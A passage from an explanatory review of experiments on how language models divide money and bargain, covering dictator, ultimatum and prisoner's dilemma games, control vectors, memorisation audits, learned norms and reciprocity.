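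The researchers also changed the models' internal activity directly. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed in a few words, such as "rationally optimizing agent" and "fair and equitable agent", and recorded the numbers each prompt produced in the network's layers. The difference between the two sets of numbers is a *control vector*. Adding a multiple of this vector to the layers' numbers while the model plays pushes its behaviour towards one description or the other.

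The vector built from the currency-trading prompts changed offers in the ordinary dictator game. Pushing towards optimisation moved offers towards zero, and pushing towards fairness moved them towards half. At extreme strengths, even Gemma 3, which otherwise gave nothing, made more equal offers.

This is causal evidence that something inside the models can shift their offers and that it carries over from one description to another. It doesn't show that the same thing produces their offers when nobody intervenes. The vector comes from instructions to be a certain kind of agent, so it may represent playing a role rather than disliking inequality. Assigned personalities had much less effect. Differences between detailed fictional characters explained about 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers but no more than 6% in the other six models tested. (Developers can also instil a preference deliberately,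 by fine-tuning a model on the choices that a utility function implies.)

### Six models and four stakes

Araujo and Uhlig show in the most detail how ultimatum offers vary. They had six models divide $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000, playing for themselves or advising a person, against a person or another AI. The table shows each model's averages.

| Model | Average offer | Lowest acceptable share |
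|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

On average, GPT-5 mini comes close to the selfish prediction in both roles, while Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 give away well over half. But the results differ widely between conditions. According to the regression estimates, the DeepSeek model, when playing for itself, offered another AI 54% of $10 but only about 6% of $10,000.

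For Mistral and both Llama models, the share offered also fell as the stake rose. A cautious proposer might do this, since people tend to accept smaller shares of larger sums. The Fehr-Schmidt formula instead predicts a constant share. Neither explanation fits Gemma 3, which advised people to offer an AI almost nothing from $10 but roughly 86% of $10,000.

Four models offered more when the responder was a person than when it was software: DeepSeek by 27 percentage points, Llama 3.2 by 13, and GPT-5 mini and Mistral by about 7 each. Gemma 3 offered people 24 points less. Caution could explain the higher offers if the models expect people to refuse low offers and software to accept them, but so could a norm of treating people fairly.

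The advice prompts are more informative because the responder can reject the offer either way, so caution about rejection should not create a gap between what a model offers when it plays for itself and what it advises a person to offer. With $10 to divide against another AI, Llama 3.3 offered about 92% when it played for itself and advised a person to offer 20%. DeepSeek's offers were 13 percentage points lower when it gave advice, GPT-5 mini's 10 and Llama 3.2's 5, while Gemma 3 and Mistral showed no clear difference. A model would show such a gap if it had learned to put other people's interests before its own but also to look after its user.

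Araujo and Uhlig suspect that training on human feedback has overcorrected some models towards politeness. Their experiment cannot confirm this because it did not include versions of the same models from before that training.

They also estimated how much money each model gave up. For a human responder, they assumed a threshold of 25%, so a proposer can keep at most 75%. For an AI responder, they used the model's own stated threshold. They found that every model gave up money by this measure, and concluded that the models do not maximise their expected payoff.

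The measure treats acceptance as certain above the threshold and impossible below it. The selfish proposer in the worked example at the start of this section keeps 60 out of 100. The measure would count this as giving up a fifth of the available 75, even though no other offer has a higher expected payoff. Low offers can also count as losses. GPT-5 mini gave up about 92% when it advised a person playing against another person, because it usually recommended offers far below the assumed threshold. A large loss on this measure is therefore not a sign of generosity.

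### What the written reasons are worth

Many of the models' explanations treat rejection as the main danger. They often present fairness as a way to get the offer accepted, and some recommend giving more because the other player's threshold is unknown. The abstract of the paper's revised version says the altruistic offers "actually reflect acceptance risk". Araujo and Uhlig describe the models' reasoning as puzzling to a human observer.

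The explanations do not always support the offers, though. Mistral advised one person to keep $1 and give $9 to an AI to make a deal more likely. That offer earns the person more on average than an equal split only if the AI would refuse that split more than 80% of the time. Mistral itself would on average accept about 47% of the money. Other explanations call the ultimatum game "zero-sum", although a rejection costs both players money, or appeal to tit-for-tat, although the game has only one round.

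The required answer format put the explanation before the numbers, so the model produced its offer with the explanation already in its context. The explanation could have influenced the offer, or the same habit could have produced both. Cook and colleagues' results suggest that the explanation usually matters little, at least in the dictator game. Asking for a rationale changed typical offers by about 6 percentage points for Mistral Small 3.1, about 4 for Llama 4 Maverick, and 3 or less for the other models.

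Phi 4's remark about commonly accepted offers raises a further doubt, because acceptance had no value to the first player in that game. A model's stated concern about rejection is more credible if it offers less when rejection becomes less likely or would reduce its payoff by less. The written reasons are best treated as hypotheses to test in this way.

### Generous proposers, undemanding responders

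Several models offer generous shares but would accept very little themselves. Llama 3.3 offered 44% on average and would settle for 10%. The contrast is sharpest in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025), which ran each game 100 times with four models. GPT-4o (the November 2024 version) gave away $50 out of $100 every time it was the dictator and was willing to accept $1 every time it was the responder. Every model in the study except DeepSeek-V3 accepted less than people do.

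In the Fehr-Schmidt formula, GPT-4o's choices imply guilt (dislike of being ahead) of at least 0.5 and envy (dislike of being behind) of about 0.01. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. General inequality aversion is a poor description of this model, because someone who disliked inequality itself would object to a split of $99 and $1 whichever side they were on.

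Self-interest combined with caution about rejection could explain GPT-4o's high ultimatum offers and low acceptance thresholds, but not its gifts as dictator. Concern for others, but not for the model's own share, fits all three choices. If the model cared only about the players' combined earnings, it would accept $1, because rejection also destroys the other $99. But that would not explain why it gives away $50 as dictator.

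GPT-4o may also have learned a separate answer for each role. Half is the familiar fair offer for a proposer, and the smallest positive amount is the textbook minimum for a responder to accept. Changing the payoffs so that these answers no longer make sense could help test this. People also reject low offers because of what they think the proposer intended, and a model that ignores intentions would lack that reason to refuse.

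The stated thresholds deserve some caution. Wang and colleagues found that giving models a list of options instead of letting them name any number significantly changed the results in 11 of 20 comparisons across models and decisions. Assigned personalities affected the responder's decision more often than any other decision. Araujo and Uhlig's small Llama model required half in most conditions but accepted almost anything when it played for itself against another AI.

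If low acceptance thresholds do carry over to real negotiations, two models may still divide a sum equally, but a proposer that discovers the other side will accept $1 can take nearly everything.

### Fair outcomes from weak bargaining

In longer negotiations, players can reach equal outcomes without valuing equality. A seller may name a round price that happens to be in the middle, or a buyer may accept the first tolerable offer. Two poor bargainers may also make equally large mistakes that offset each other.

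*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined the individual steps of a negotiation as well as its result. The researchers recruited 216 people to trade coloured chips in groups of three. Green chips were worth $0.50 to everyone, while each player had a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for every other colour. Players could gain by trading away chips they valued less than others did, and they had a chance to receive their gains in real money. The researchers then repeated the games from the same starting positions with groups of GPT-4o agents, Gemini 1.5 Pro agents, and *Bayesian agents*, programs that estimate the other players' values and choose the trade with the highest expected gain.

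In the version with three colours, GPT-4o groups achieved 62% of the greatest possible total gain and human groups 59%, but they traded differently. People tended to offer as many chips as they asked for. The language models often offered more than they requested, sometimes five chips for one, and proposed trades that gained them little or lost them money. Other copies of the same model usually accepted these offers. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they offered and were often rejected, yet they achieved the highest total gains, between 74% and 80% of the maximum depending on the version.

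Qian and colleagues found that GPT-4o agents often missed better deals because they had accepted earlier offers that used up their chips. In one game, a player swapped nine red chips worth $0.10 each to them for nine blue ones worth $0.30 each, a gain of $1.80. On the next turn, someone offered ten blue for ten red, which would have earned $2.00, but the player had only one red chip left.

They suggest that the models' concessions may come from training on cooperative dialogue, from caution, or from a learned aversion to unequal outcomes, but their data don't distinguish between these causes. If three copies of a model each concede on their own turns, the concessions may roughly cancel out and leave similar payoffs, even if no copy compares its payoff with the others'. The human pattern isn't clear evidence of fairness either, because swapping ten chips for ten can be worth far more to one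 player than to the other.

Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, had six newer models bargain with each other over the price of an item. In one experiment, the seller's cost was a random number between 20 and 40, and the buyer's maximum was between 60 and 80. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each playing against itself, tended to open with round prices, especially 50. With those ranges, 50 is the average midpoint between cost and maximum, so a seller that opens at 50 out of habit will split the gain about equally on average if the buyer accepts.

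Other results support this reading. When Ríos and colleagues varied the gap between the seller's cost and the buyer's maximum, the seller gained more than the buyer when the gap was small and less when it was large. The two gained equally only near a gap of 50 for Claude and 65 for Gemini. Negotiators that aimed for equal gains would have reached them at every gap size.

Ríos and colleagues attribute much of the result to *anchoring*, in which the first number mentioned pulls the final agreement towards it. The correlation between opening and final prices was about 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini, where 1 means that the two prices rank the games identically. But the researchers first rescaled both prices by the same cost and maximum, which can create a correlation by itself. If every game opened at 55 and closed at 50, the rescaled prices would rise and fall together even if the opening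 had no influence. A better test would assign the opening price at random.

Pairing a negotiator with a weaker partner helps show whether it splits equally out of fairness or only because both sides bargain badly. A fair negotiator should still leave the weaker partner a reasonable share, while one that split equally only because of bad bargaining will take more. In the study's ultimatum game with several rounds, Gemini 2.5 Pro earned an average of 83.35 as proposer against GPT-4.1 mini, and generally earned more than the other proposers.

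Fair models are not always weak bargainers, though. Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, compared nine variants of language models as they divided items that each side valued differently. They measured the players' total benefit and whether either would rather have had the other's share. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o balanced the two best and were also the hardest to exploit, so weak bargaining probably doesn't explain their fair results. A rigid, tough strategy exposed weaknesses in Gemini and Claude models, and strategic advice in the prompt reduced blatant mistakes. If a model's offers become less generous after such advice, some of the original generosity was probably a mistake.

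## Norms learned from human text and from feedback

A model that offers half may have learned to do so from accounts of the ultimatum game, from a wider rule that people should share equally, or from training that rewarded agreeable answers. None of these requires the model to calculate its payoffs, but they could lead to different behaviour outside the laboratory. A model that has only learned how people play the ultimatum game might still bargain hard over a used car.

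### Three things a model could have learned

A *memorised result* is knowledge of how a particular experiment turned out, or of its textbook solution. These differ for the ultimatum game, since people often refuse low offers that the textbook responder accepts. A model could have memorised either one, or a different answer for each role, as GPT-4o may have done.

A *general norm of equal division* applies wherever two parties have something to share and neither has a better claim to it, so a model can follow it without recognising the situation from an experiment.

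An *assistant's habit of pleasing the other side* would come mainly from instruction tuning and human feedback, if raters prefer accommodating answers. It would make a model generous in its offers and easily satisfied with what it gets in return. It could also explain offers of more than half, which a norm of equal division cannot explain.

| Change to the game | Memorised result | Norm of equal division | Habit of pleasing |
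|---|---|---|---|
| A new story hides the famous game | The usual behaviour disappears if the model no longer recognises the game | The model still offers half, if the story is still about sharing | The model is still generous, if there is someone to please |
| The model receives a very low offer | It refuses or accepts, depending on what it memorised | It refuses | It accepts |
| Refusing now pays more than accepting | It responds as in the original game | It still judges the offer by how equal it is | It still accepts |

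Disguising the game is not a fully decisive test, because a new story can also remove the impression that two people are sharing something, as the currency-trading version of the dictator game did. Researchers can instead use an *altered-payoff test*, in which they change a familiar game so that the well-known human behaviour is no longer advantageous. A model that calculates should change its behaviour to match, but if it doesn't, the test can't show which of the three habits is responsible.

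### The dispute over data leakage

*Data leakage* occurs when researchers test a model on material that was in its training data. A dispute about leakage in experiments of this kind began with the naming game, which involves no bargaining. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli paired language models at random and asked each to pick a word. Each model earned 100 points if the two words matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Whole populations came to agree on one word, although each model saw only the results of its own past games.

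Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may already have known how such games end. They showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the setup resembled anything in social science. Most models usually recognised a coordination game and knew that a player should repeat a successful choice. Fewer could predict that the whole population would converge. Barrie and Törnberg conclude that nobody can tell from the results whether the models formed a convention or reproduced published findings. They doubt that rewording the game would help, because a model could still recognise its structure. A completely new game would avoid the problem, but researchers would have to show that it captures something interesting about people.

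They add that research affects people too. Economics students, for example, are more likely than others to reach the equilibrium outcome in coordination games.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) argue in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that recognising the naming game does not tell a model which word to choose. A small group of agents that always chose a different word could also overturn an established convention, whereas models reciting a known outcome would have ignored that group. They also argue more generally that a model can recognise a game without using what it knows about it.

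The first of these arguments doesn't apply to bargaining, because the ultimatum game has both a textbook solution and a famous human result. Flint Ashery and colleagues concede this. In informal trials in early 2024, they asked models about their choices in the ultimatum game, and most answered that they had relied on the existing literature. The trials were not systematic, and a model's stated reasons are weak evidence. Better evidence comes from changing the game and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

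### GPT-4 and the extra turn

Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, made such a change using their platform NegotiationArena. They tested a November 2023 version of GPT-4, since replaced by newer models. In the standard ultimatum game, they offered it every amount from 0 to 10 units out of 10 and repeated each offer 20 times. It accepted almost every positive offer, as textbook game theory recommends, and sometimes named the ultimatum game in its written reasoning.

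They then added a turn to the game, so that Player 1 made an offer, Player 2 replied with a counter-offer, and Player 1 could accept it or leave both with nothing. Player 1's last decision is the same as the responder's in the standard game, so a player who cares only about money should again accept any positive amount. In this position, however, GPT-4 accepted lower offers less often.

Bianchi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 had learned the right answer for the standard game but could not fully generalise it. GPT-4 had probably memorised a textbook rule tied to the familiar form of the game, because if it had worked out that something is better than nothing, it should have done so in both versions.

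The extra turn also changed GPT-4's position, though. Player 1 starts with the money in NegotiationArena's ultimatum game, so once the other player had turned down GPT-4's first offer, GPT-4 was deciding as a responder whether to give up most of a sum it already held. People might also be less accommodating in that position.

The result also shows that memorisation can make a model look less fair. GPT-4 gave the selfish textbook answer when the game was familiar, and began to reject unequal offers only when the game became less familiar. A test that removes memorised answers may therefore reveal either more or less concern for fairness.

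### Paying the responder to refuse

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested memorisation across twelve open-weight models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download. The audit, published in August 2026, covers five types of game, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma, bargaining games and the naming game. Each came in four versions:

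- the standard game
- a disguised version with a new story and new labels but the same payoffs
- a version with new wording and shifted numbers
- an altered-payoff version, in which the result known from human experiments is no longer the profitable one

In the altered ultimatum game, the players divide 100 points as usual, but a responder who refuses receives 40 points instead of nothing. To get the most points, a responder should refuse any offer below 40 and accept any offer above 40, and can do either when the offer is exactly 40.

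Bin Tareaf also asked the models, outside the game, whether they could name the experiment. Their answers did not predict how they behaved in any of the altered versions. This supports the distinction between recognising a game and relying on knowledge of it, and weakens any argument based on recognition alone.

Most offers in the altered game cannot distinguish memory from calculation. According to the audit, human responders typically refuse offers below about a third of the sum. A model that had memorised this pattern would respond as follows:

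| Offer | Memorised human pattern | Calculation, when refusing pays 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 33 or 37 | Accept | Refuse |
| 45 | Accept | Accept |

Only offers between 30 and 40 separate the two. In the original design, each model played against itself, so it received only the offers it made as proposer. Seven of the nine models never made an offer in that range. Bin Tareaf therefore added fixed offers of 10, 20, 25, 30, 33, 37, 40, 45 and 50, with twenty games at each amount in both the standard and the altered version.

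According to the audit, only a small version of DeepSeek's R1 placed its threshold correctly. It was also the only model in the group trained to reason at length. It refused offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 and above. Five other models had a clear threshold in the altered game, and it differed from their behaviour in the standard game. The table gives the highest offer each refused (the number after each Qwen or Mistral name is the model's size in billions of weights).

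| Model | Standard game | Refusing pays 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 25 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 33 | 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 50 | 45 |
| Qwen3-32B | no threshold | 30 |

Qwen3-32B is the audit's clearest case of memory. It had no threshold in the standard game, but when refusing earned 40 points, it adopted a threshold of 30, which is closer to the audit's figure for people than to the profitable threshold of 40. It lost 7 and 3 points by accepting offers of 33 and 37. However, the human threshold is less sharp than this suggests. Students refuse only about half of 20% offers, so a threshold of 30 matches human behaviour loosely at best. Qwen3-32B may instead have responded to the higher reward for refusing, but by too little.

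The audit describes Qwen3-14B and Qwen2.5-7B as moving their thresholds only part of the way. This seems to understate Qwen2.5-7B's shift, because a model that refuses an offer of 40 and receives 40 for refusing loses nothing, so its threshold is as profitable as the R1 model's. Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-7B refused fewer offers once refusing paid more, when the change should have led them to refuse more.

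The thresholds of three other models did not move. Two of them, Qwen1.5-7B and Gemma-2, refused nearly every offer even in the standard game, where refusing always costs money. The remaining three models, Qwen3-8B, Phi-3 and Llama 3.1, had no clear threshold in the altered game. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, including offers of 10 when refusing would have earned it 40.

Bin Tareaf reads this last pattern as a failure to respond to the situation. But Qwen3-8B's choices also fit a habit of pleasing the proposer, or the memorised textbook rule of accepting any positive offer, which GPT-4 followed in NegotiationArena. Any offer below 40 can help test for either tendency, because a model with that tendency tends to accept even though refusing has the higher payoff. Offers from 30 to 40 are especially informative only if the model has memorised the human threshold instead.

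The models' offers as proposers are separate evidence of which habit they follow. If they were reproducing the average from human experiments, they should have offered about 40%. Only one of the twelve matched that figure within the audit's margin, while seven offered between 47% and 51% on average. A norm of equal division explains this better than a memorised average, but a memory of the most common human offer, which is half, would explain it as well as the norm does. The R1 model, the only one that calculated well as a responder, made the lowest offers, at 20%. Low offers don't reliably indicate calculation, though, because Gemma-2 and Qwen3-8B offered only 22%.

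### Memorised habits in the other games

The audit's altered prisoner's dilemma gives more distinctive evidence of memory. In this version, cooperating paid more than defecting in every round, whatever the other player did. Qwen3-32B always cooperated in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of the final rounds. People often defect in the last round of the ordinary game, when their partner can no longer retaliate. Defecting gained nothing in the altered game, so the most natural explanation is that the model carried over a habit from the ordinary one. Three of the ten models that could be compared showed this effect.

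The naming game provided more complicated evidence on the leakage dispute. Six models reached a shared name as quickly as the audit could detect one. In the five with full surviving records, each of the first twenty pairings matched on the first of ten listed names. This immediate agreement resembled retrieval of a known outcome, but it depended partly on every agent seeing the names in the same order. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent the same names in a different order, these five models needed 75 to 129 interactions instead of 50. They still settled on the same name as before, which showed that the copies shared a preference for a particular label but needed to negotiate when the list order no longer helped them agree. Copies of one model can therefore be likely to choose the same answer even in a game without a textbook answer.

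Some of the behaviour was too fragile to call a norm. Swapping the order of the two actions in the prisoner's dilemma prompt lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points. That order should not affect a fairness rule or a payoff calculation.

The audit has considerable limits. It has one author, and no independent analyst checked the code. All twelve models are small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current systems. The finding about reasoning comes from one model, which completed only part of the programme. The Qwen3 models might have placed their thresholds correctly if Bin Tareaf had not switched off their optional reasoning. The analysis plan was public about three hours before the first run, but it fixed the criteria for detecting memorisation only in games other than the ultimatum game.

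### Equal division when the answer is not obvious

An equal split of $100 is a familiar round number, but a general norm should also influence a model when equality is harder to find. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to act as neutral planners and divide objects among people who valued them differently. Each model answered every problem 100 times.

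In such problems, "equal" can mean several things. For example, one person might value three objects at 45, 20 and 35, while another values them at 35, 40 and 25.

- Giving the first object to the first person and the second object to the second person yields values of 45 and 40. Neither would prefer the other's object, which makes the division *envy-free*.
- Giving the third object to the first person and the first object to the second person yields exactly 35 each. The values are equal, but the first person would rather have the other object.
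- Giving the first and third objects to the first person, and the second object to the second person, yields 80 and 40, the largest possible total.

People in an earlier experiment often chose divisions that minimised inequality, but the models rarely did unless the division was also envy-free. When the prompt did not explicitly ask for fairness, they tended to maximise the total. Yet when Hosseini and Khanna gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet a list of divisions and asked which was fairest, both consistently picked the most equal one. These two models could recognise an equal outcome as fair but did not construct one. Their equal offers in simple bargaining games may therefore depend partly on how easy it is to calculate half of $100.

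Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, put models in the position of a recipient instead. Each model played one of four pirates who had found ten objects. The researchers told it what each object was worth to it and which ones it would receive, then asked whether its share was acceptable. In other versions, it could swap its share with another pirate's. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of 150 people asked the same questions.

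The models applied stricter standards than people did. They usually approved of envy-free shares, but their approval fell sharply when a division met only a weaker standard, such as one where removing a single object would end the envy. The pattern persisted when the pirates became siblings, competitors or refugees, when the treasure became relief supplies, and when the prompt assigned the model different personas. This is what we would expect if the models had learned a general norm rather than memorised one experiment. But their criteria changed with the question. Some models checked whether a share was large enough when asked if it was acceptable, but looked for a better payoff when offered a swap.

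Han and colleagues found that models almost never accepted a swap that helped another pirate but left the model worse off, although people sometimes accepted such swaps. This result doesn't fit well with a habit of pleasing others. If models have such a habit, it doesn't operate in every situation where another party could benefit.

### One norm or a repertoire

Human text includes hard bargaining as well as fair splits, so a model may have learned many ways to divide money, and which one it uses may depend on the prompt. Researchers can test this by giving the model a character to play.

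In *When artificial minds negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026) prompted 17 open models with five levels of selfishness. At the lowest level, the prompt described the model as rarely harming others and putting fairness first. At the highest, the prompt read, "You ruthlessly pursue your own interests". Proposers had €40 and could offer either €20 or €8. Responders always faced the €8 offer.

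Across the models, the share of fair offers fell from 91% at the lowest level to 42% at the middle one and 17% at the highest. Among human players in an earlier study, whose selfishness was measured by questionnaire, it fell from 90% to 34%. A short description can therefore move the average model from almost always splitting equally to rarely doing so, which is hard to reconcile with a single fixed norm. The models still differed greatly, with overall rates of fair offers between 2% and 94%, so the prompt selects from a range of behaviours that is more flexible in some models than in others.

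Responders' choices changed much less. They accepted the €8 offer in 69% of games at the lowest level of selfishness, 92% at the middle one and 75% at the highest. But their written reasons mentioned fairness much less often as the assigned selfishness rose. Ferraz and colleagues conclude that the prompts altered what responders wrote without a matching change in what they chose.

Acceptance might stay high for a simpler reason, since selfish and kind responders can both prefer to accept. A selfish responder accepts because €8 is better than nothing, while a kind one may accept because refusing would cost the proposer €32. A flat acceptance rate therefore does not show that the assigned character had no effect. In a follow-up with five models, the researchers stated what each level of selfishness implied for the payoffs, and responders' choices then followed the assigned level more closely.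 How far the models' responders differ from people is unclear, because the paper makes contradictory statements about whether more selfish people accept unfair offers more or less often.

Earlier experiments suggest that GPT-3.5, now retired, had a fairly coarse repertoire of social behaviour. In *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (2023), versions of the model played the dictator game after prompts for altruism, cooperation, competitiveness or selfishness. Selfish and competitive prompts reduced giving compared with a neutral prompt. In two of the versions, giving did not differ statistically significantly between altruistic and cooperative prompts, although an altruist would give more than half and a cooperative partner might not.

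Most real users will not assign a negotiator a character, so its default behaviour matters more than its behaviour in an assigned role. *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (2023) proposes a way to identify this default. If a model can play many roles, and its choices barely change when the prompt assigns one of them, that role may be close to its default. Pretraining could supply the range of roles, and later training could determine which one becomes the default.

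### Has anyone shown that feedback causes generosity?

Human feedback could plausibly make models over-generous by default, because raters might reward politeness and concession in ordinary conversation and models might then carry both into bargaining. Araujo and Uhlig suspect this, and Qian and colleagues raise a similar possibility. Ferraz and colleagues make a related guess that safety training may make it harder for models to play the most selfish characters. None of these studies tested these explanations, because the researchers observed only finished models.

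A direct test would compare one model before and after human feedback, using the same games and the same method of reading its answers. The 2023 study of cooperativeness came closest. It compared GPT-3 models of several sizes with instruction-tuned versions in games including the dictator and ultimatum games. Assigned roles substantially changed the largest tuned model's choices, and the study suggests that further instruction tuning improved the models' ability to play roles. That flexibility does not establish that tuning made them more generous. Instruction tuning also includes learning from example answers, so even a clear difference would not isolate the effect of human ratings.

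Comparisons between finished models have the same weakness. In Bin Tareaf's repeated prisoner's dilemma, Qwen1.5-7B cooperated in 7% of rounds, while Qwen2.5-7B, a later release of about the same size from the same laboratory, cooperated in all of them. Both models learned from large amounts of human text, so that exposure alone does not determine how cooperative a model becomes. But the two releases may differ in both pretraining data and later training, so the comparison cannot show which one caused the change.

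Ferraz and colleagues found that Llama 2 Uncensored accepted the unfair €8 offer in only about 20% of games, while five other models always accepted it. This is consistent with the idea that ordinary assistant training makes responders undemanding. However, the study did not include the standard version of Llama 2, so the low rate may come from the underlying model.

Han and colleagues trained Phi-4-14B and Gemma-3-27B further on human judgements of fairness. Agreement with people improved unevenly, and mainly because the models learned to give the most common human answer, without reproducing the variety of human opinion. Han and colleagues think the available datasets are too small to teach more than imitation. Their results show that further training on human judgements can push a model towards one standard answer, but not that ratings of ordinary conversations make a model more generous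 with money.

Prompting a model in different languages could provide evidence about whether its norms come from pretraining. Ultimatum offers vary between societies, so a model that learned its norms from text might divide money differently in Spanish than in English. Ferraz and colleagues raise a related concern, since their human players were in Germany while the models had learned mostly from English text. A difference between languages could also arise because a model understands one language better than another, or has read more about the ultimatum game in English.

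## Reciprocity toward a fair or unfair partner

A reciprocator responds to how its partner has behaved, even when it has nothing to gain later, whereas a player following a norm of equal division ignores that behaviour. Other kinds of player can look like reciprocators, though.

A repeated prisoner's dilemma might pay each player $3 per round for mutual cooperation, or $5 to a lone defector and nothing to the other player. If the partner has cooperated throughout and will probably do so again in the last round, a strategic player defects for $5, while a reciprocator cooperates for $3. An inequality-averse player also cooperates if their guilt parameter β is above 0.4, because the disutility of being $5 ahead then outweighs the extra $2.

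Removing future rounds therefore rules out strategy as an explanation, but not inequality aversion. To rule that out too, researchers have to keep the payoffs the same and change only whether the partner is responsible for them.

### Rabin's measure of kindness

The economist Matthew Rabin put responsibility into a formula. Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, starts from the observation that people like to help those who help them and hurt those who hurt them. He measures how kind a choice is by comparing what the other player gets with what the other player could have got:

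kindness = (payoff given − equitable payoff) / (highest possible payoff − lowest possible payoff)

These are all the other player's payoffs. The equitable payoff is halfway between the highest and lowest payoffs the chooser could have given, excluding options that make someone worse off and benefit nobody. A chooser who cannot affect the other player's payoff has a kindness of zero.

Suppose a proposer has only two options for dividing $10 and expects the responder to accept either. One option is 8–2, which means $8 for the proposer and $2 for the responder. The kindness of offering 8–2 depends on the other option:

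| Other option | Responder's equitable payoff | Kindness of offering 8–2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5–5 | $3.50 | −0.5 |
| 2–8 | $5.00 | −0.5 |
| 8–2 (no real choice) | $2.00 | 0 |
| 10–0 | $1.00 | +0.5 |

The same $2 is unkind if the proposer passed over an equal split, and kind if the only alternative was to give nothing.

In Rabin's model, a player's utility is their money plus a fairness term. The fairness term is the kindness they believe they are receiving, multiplied by one plus their own kindness. If the kindness received is negative, being unkind in return raises utility. Multiplying every payoff by a hundred leaves the kindness scores unchanged, so money matters relatively more as the stakes grow.

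Rabin designed the formula for games in which both players move at once, so these scores only illustrate the idea. They also show a weakness in the formula, which always gives a score of plus or minus a half when there are two efficient options. It therefore treats a proposer who refuses to split equally as no worse than one who refuses to take the small share, though many responders would probably forgive the second more easily.

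### Same offer, different responsibility

Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, tested whether responders care what else the proposer could have offered. In their small ultimatum game, the proposer chose between an 8–2 split and one alternative, which varied. Responders rejected the same 8–2 offer at different rates depending on the alternative, and more often when the proposer could have offered an equal split.

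A dislike of unequal outcomes alone cannot produce this difference. Under the Fehr-Schmidt formula, accepting 8–2 is worth 2 − 6α to the responder, where α is the responder's envy parameter, and rejecting it is worth zero. The responder therefore rejects the offer if α is above one third and accepts it if α is lower, regardless of what else the proposer could have offered. Falk and colleagues conclude that models based only on the distribution of money cannot fully explain why people punish unfair treatment.

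Sally Blount's 1995 paper *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair* compared offers from people with offers from a random device. A device has no intentions, so a responder who rejects its offer can only be objecting to the outcome or the procedure. Human responders are more willing to accept a low offer from a random device than from a person who profits from it.

People also care about the outcome itself. *When Fairness Matters* (Harvey, Nickerson and Wozniak, 2023) varied whether a proposer or a lottery chose the offer, along with the players' racial identities. Unequal offers were more likely to fail in every condition, including when a lottery assigned them. So people appear to respond to both the proposer's intentions and the outcome, and an experiment that shows one motive does not rule out the other.

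Reciprocity can also mean being generous to a stranger and then stopping once the stranger turns out to be selfish. Charness and Rabin found that their subjects cared more about raising everyone's payoffs, especially the lowest, than about narrowing the differences between them. But the subjects became less willing to sacrifice for a fair outcome when others were unwilling to do so.

EconPort's *Mini-Ultimatum Game Experiment*, a teaching module, adds two dictator games as controls. One is the usual check on whether proposers make fair offers because they fear rejection. The other tests whether responders reject unequal offers to punish the proposer or because they dislike inequality. If a player prefers nothing for both to an unequal split even when no proposer has acted, punishment isn't needed to explain the refusal.

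### GPT-4 after one defection

Most evidence on reciprocity in language models comes from repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all since replaced, play ten-round games against each other and against simple programs. One program defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine, but GPT-4 never cooperated with it again after the first round. The result held when the researchers reordered or relabelled the options, or changed the payoffs from points to dollars or coins.

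Defection that looks like a grudge can also come from a player with no interest in its partner's conduct. In a game of known length, backward induction leads to defection in every round. Defecting also earns the most points against a program that will cooperate regardless. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 in advance that its partner would defect once and then always cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds. That maximised its points, although it could also have been punishing the defection it had been told to expect.

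A further version comes closer to testing intentions. When the researchers told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it began cooperating again in the third round. The first defection reduced GPT-4's payoff by the same amount as before, so inequality aversion does not easily explain the change. Reciprocity fits better, because a reciprocator has less reason to punish an accident. But the remark also changes what to expect in later rounds, since a partner who defected by accident is more likely to cooperate from then on. It may also have implied that forgiveness was the appropriate response.

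Akata and colleagues do not analyse the last round separately. A defection in that round against a partner who had defected would have been hard to interpret, because the model could be punishing the partner or acting out of self-interest. Cooperation in the last round with a partner who had always cooperated would be more informative, because a self-interested model would defect.

### Partners who cannot be influenced

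*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) used longer games and a wider range of partners. Llama 2 and Llama 3 (both with 70 billion parameters) and GPT-3.5 each played 100-round games against opponents that cooperated with a fixed probability. The researchers repeated each game 100 times. They also quizzed the models on the rules and the history of play. Accuracy was between 80% and 100% on most questions, so the results are unlikely to be due to gross misunderstanding.

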